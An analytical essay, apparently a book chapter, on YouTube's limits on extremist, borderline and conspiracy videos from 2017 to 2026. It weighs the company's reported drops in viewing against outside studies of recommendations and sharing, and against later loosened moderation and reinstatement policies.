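In 2017, YouTube tightened its limits on white supremacist videos by restricting recommendations and disabling features such as comments and sharing. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reports that views of the affected videos fell by 80 percent on average. On June 5, 2019, the company banned videos alleging that one group's superiority justifies discrimination against others, as well as videos denying that the Holocaust or the Sandy Hook school shooting happened.

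Channels that repeatedly came close to breaking the hate speech rules could lose their advertising income and Super Chat. YouTube cut off advertising income for Steven Crowder and Red Ice TV while it removed other videos, according to OILab's *4chan's YouTube*.

YouTube removed Red Ice's main channel in October 2019 and a backup channel about a week later. In June 2020 it removed the channels of Stefan Molyneux, David Duke and Richard Spencer. Chen and colleagues began recording Americans' viewing the following month, after some of the best-known extremists had been removed, so their low figures for extremist channels can't show how large the audience would have been without the removals.

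### How much viewing fell

The 80 percent fall after the 2017 limits apparently covers all views of those videos, however people reached them. Determined viewers could have searched for the videos instead, so the fall suggests that most of the audience wasn't determined to watch. But YouTube disabled sharing and comments at the same time, so the loss of recommendations may account for only part of the fall. Most videos also lose viewers as they age, and YouTube doesn't say whether it corrected for this.

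These limits may also help explain why views of Alt-Right videos began falling in 2017 in Munger and Phillips's data, well before the borderline policy. They are less likely to explain the similar fall among Alt-Lite channels, because few of those channels' videos were openly supremacist. Despite the limits, far-right channels' share of viewing time rose between 2016 and 2019 in the Nielsen records.

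In June 2019, YouTube reported a fall of more than 50 percent for borderline videos, and in December it reported an average fall of 70 percent. The second figure compares September and October with January. It counts only American watch time that came from recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel, so readers can infer little from it about total viewing. Suppose Americans watched 100 hours of borderline video in January, in the proportions below.

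| How people reached the videos | Hours in January | Hours in October |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to non-subscribers | 40 | 12 |
| Recommendations to subscribers | 20 | 20 |
| Search, subscriptions feed and links | 40 | 40 |
| All borderline viewing | 100 | 72 |

The first row falls by 70 percent and the total by 28 percent. If people responded to the lost recommendations with 10 hours of extra searching, the total would fall by only 18 percent. YouTube published neither the total nor the number of hours behind its percentage. It is also unclear whether the June figure is a fall in watch time or in views. The post on YouTube's own blog uses watch time, while Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), the version on its Indian blog, uses views.

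YouTube said that borderline videos made up a fraction of 1 percent of American viewing, a smaller share than meditation videos. If the same was true in earlier years, limiting them would have barely reduced watch time, and fear of missing the billion-hour target would have been a poor reason to reject Zunger's tier. Managers may not have known how small the category was, though the employee who wanted to track such videos in a spreadsheet might have been able to tell them.

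### An outside check on conspiracy recommendations

Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid measured the change independently in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their program, which had no viewing history, opened the latest video from each of about 1,100 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 suggestions. They analysed the 1,000 most recommended videos each day, and more than 8 million recommendations in all.

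They trained a classifier on about 1,100 videos to estimate the probability $p_j$ that video $j$ promotes a conspiracy theory. If YouTube recommended video $j$ a total of $n_j$ times, the share of conspiratorial recommendations was

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{p_j > 0.5} n_j\, p_j}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

For example, if 10 of 100 recommendations lead to videos with a probability of 0.8 and the rest lead to videos below 0.5, the share is 8 percent. The researchers also calculated a version that gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, since more people would see them.

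The plain share reached almost 10 percent at the end of 2018. It fell steadily from April 2019, reaching 3 percent at the start of June. The weighted share, which had peaked at almost 6 percent, was lowest in May and then rose. By February 2020 it was only 40 percent below its level when YouTube announced the policy. An extract from Wired on the Social Science Research Council's website quotes a viewer who complained that month about how hard it had become to find conspiracy videos.

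Interest in conspiracy theories could have faded by itself after the peak, and a comparison with January 2019, which YouTube also used, starts from an unusually high point. Fading interest is a much weaker explanation for what happened to individual channels. Ten channels, including that of the British conspiracy theorist David Icke, accounted for more than 20 percent of all conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5 percent afterwards. An audience doesn't lose interest in ten channels so completely in a few months, so YouTube had almost certainly demoted them.

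Meanwhile, five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5 percent of conspiratorial recommendations to 25 percent. Faddoul's team suspects that YouTube had exempted some channels from the policy. Alternatively, the classifier may have mislabeled them, because it based 64 percent of its score on viewers' comments. A sober documentary about the pyramids could be rated conspiratorial if enough believers in ancient aliens commented on it.

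The researchers found few recommendations for videos on the three subjects that YouTube had named in January, and none for conspiracy theories about the new coronavirus. Videos about QAnon and religious prophecies still appeared regularly. They concluded that YouTube could suppress a subject when it chose to. They offered three possible causes for the later rise: creators learned to evade the rules, YouTube replaced manual work with software, or YouTube relaxed its criteria because people watched less.

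These results show that recommendations beside ordinary news videos had been giving conspiracy theories a good deal of exposure, and that this was not an unavoidable result of what viewers liked. They also suggest that likes and surveys had not solved the problem, since YouTube had been using them for about two years when the share peaked. But most conspiracy videos are not extreme in the sense of premise 4, and the program started from news channels of every kind, many of them established. It also could not measure whether YouTube had changed its personalised recommendations as much, so someone who had watched David Icke for years might have noticed little difference.

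### Sharing on Twitter and Reddit

A video that loses recommendations can still spread through other websites. A team led by Cody Buntain examined whether people on Twitter and Reddit shared fewer such videos after January 2019. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and checks whether later data depart from it. With $y_t$ as the number of shares on day $t$ and the announcement on day $T$, the basic model is

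$$y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t-T)D_t + e_t,$$

where $D_t$ is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it. The coefficient $c$ measures a sudden jump or drop, and $d$ measures a change in the trend.

In an early version of the study, sharing of videos from Lewis's Alternative Influence Network began to decline on both Reddit and Twitter. Sharing of conspiracy videos did not change significantly on Reddit and increased on Twitter. Sharing of make-up videos, which the policy should not have affected, did not change significantly.

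The decline for the Alternative Influence Network fits the idea that people share what YouTube shows them, but it is only suggestive. The United States held midterm elections in November 2018, and people may have shared less political video in the following months. Make-up videos can't show whether that happened. The result for conspiracy videos is a reason not to treat YouTube's 70 percent figure as a fall in their total audience, since fans may have shared them more once YouTube recommended them less.

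### Too late, or too much

Some critics think YouTube did too little, years too late. Zunger said the managers who rejected his tier were "deeply wrong", and the 2017 figures support him. If limits on supremacist videos cut their views by anything like 80 percent, similar limits in 2016 would probably have kept many people from seeing them during the election campaign. Ballard (2023) adds in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem* that YouTube still stores a vast amount of dangerous material that spreads through other social media and messaging apps, particularly among people who don't speak English. Changes to the recommender can't do much about links people share in group chats. According to Engadget's *YouTube execs reportedly shrugged off warnings about toxic videos*, reporters showed YouTube examples of neo-Nazi propaganda in 2019. The company stopped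 recommending the videos and removed their advertisements, but people could still find them by searching.

Others object that YouTube is hiding lawful opinions. Holtvluwer, in *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content*, asked the company for clear standards and warned that it would otherwise slowly edge out fringe voices. The complaint about standards seems right to me. When YouTube removes a video, its creator at least learns that it broke a rule, but creators may never find out that a video has lost recommendations. They also have little legal recourse. In 2021 an American court dismissed a suit by LGBTQ creators who believed YouTube's software was diverting viewers from their channels.

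The preference for authoritative sources also puts independent channels at a disadvantage for reasons other than accuracy. If Faddoul's classifier was right about Fox News, a large broadcaster could mix news with conspiracy theories and keep its recommendations, while a small channel that did the same could lose them. But a recommender that ignores reputation isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever is best at holding attention. Considering expertise is reasonable when a viewer asks about vaccines, but harder to justify in political commentary, where there is often no expert answer.

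### Looser rules since 2024

YouTube has since relaxed its rules on what can stay on the site. In December 2024 it told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest if no more than half of the video broke the rules, up from a quarter, according to The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. Public interest covers discussion of elections, race, gender, immigration and much else. YouTube also told moderators to ask a superior before removing anything they were unsure about.

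Because the limit is a share of running time, longer shows can contain more rule-breaking material. A ten-minute video can now include five minutes of it, and a three-hour podcast ninety minutes. In one training example, a commentator in a South Korean video of more than three hours imagined the country's former president under a guillotine. YouTube kept the video up because most of it discussed the president's impeachment and arrest, and because YouTube judged the wish "not feasible".

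A spokeswoman said YouTube was updating its exceptions to reflect new kinds of discussion, and that its goal was still to protect free expression while limiting serious harm. YouTube still enforced its rules on hate and abuse, removing 192,586 videos under them in the first quarter of 2025, 22 percent more than a year earlier. The company did not announce the looser approach at first, but in December 2025 it set out criteria for public-interest exceptions in its published rules (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

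Some banned creators can also come back. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* describes a September 2025 letter from lawyers for Alphabet, Google's parent company, responding to subpoenas from a Republican-led congressional committee. The lawyers said YouTube would offer a return to everyone it had banned under COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped. Those banned included Dan Bongino, a conservative commentator who was then deputy director of the FBI. According to EMARKETER's *YouTube will reinstate accounts banned for Biden-era misinformation violations*, YouTube planned to begin with a small group and promised not to give outside fact-checkers power over moderation.

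The offer in the letter did not cover people banned for hate speech, such as Molyneux. In October 2025 YouTube also began letting some other banned users start new channels, though they would have to rebuild their audiences from nothing. Some channels facing removal for spam now get better terms under a test described in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026). They have 30 days to fix or delete the offending videos, or they can delete everything and keep their subscribers.

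The looser rules determine which videos stay up, but YouTube can still decline to recommend any of them. The rules therefore don't undo the 2019 policy on recommendations, although they leave up more videos to which YouTube could apply it. Nobody outside the company has repeated the daily measurements of 2018 to 2020 to check whether the policy still has the same effect.

YouTube has recently described what it optimises in broad terms, as in Goodrow's testimony and Beaupré's remarks on long-term value, without specifying how much weight watch time still carries. The company is also extending its use of surveys. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube was testing questions that ask viewers to flag low-quality AI-generated videos, after it removed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them. However, YouTube still counts watch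 hours in its payment rules.
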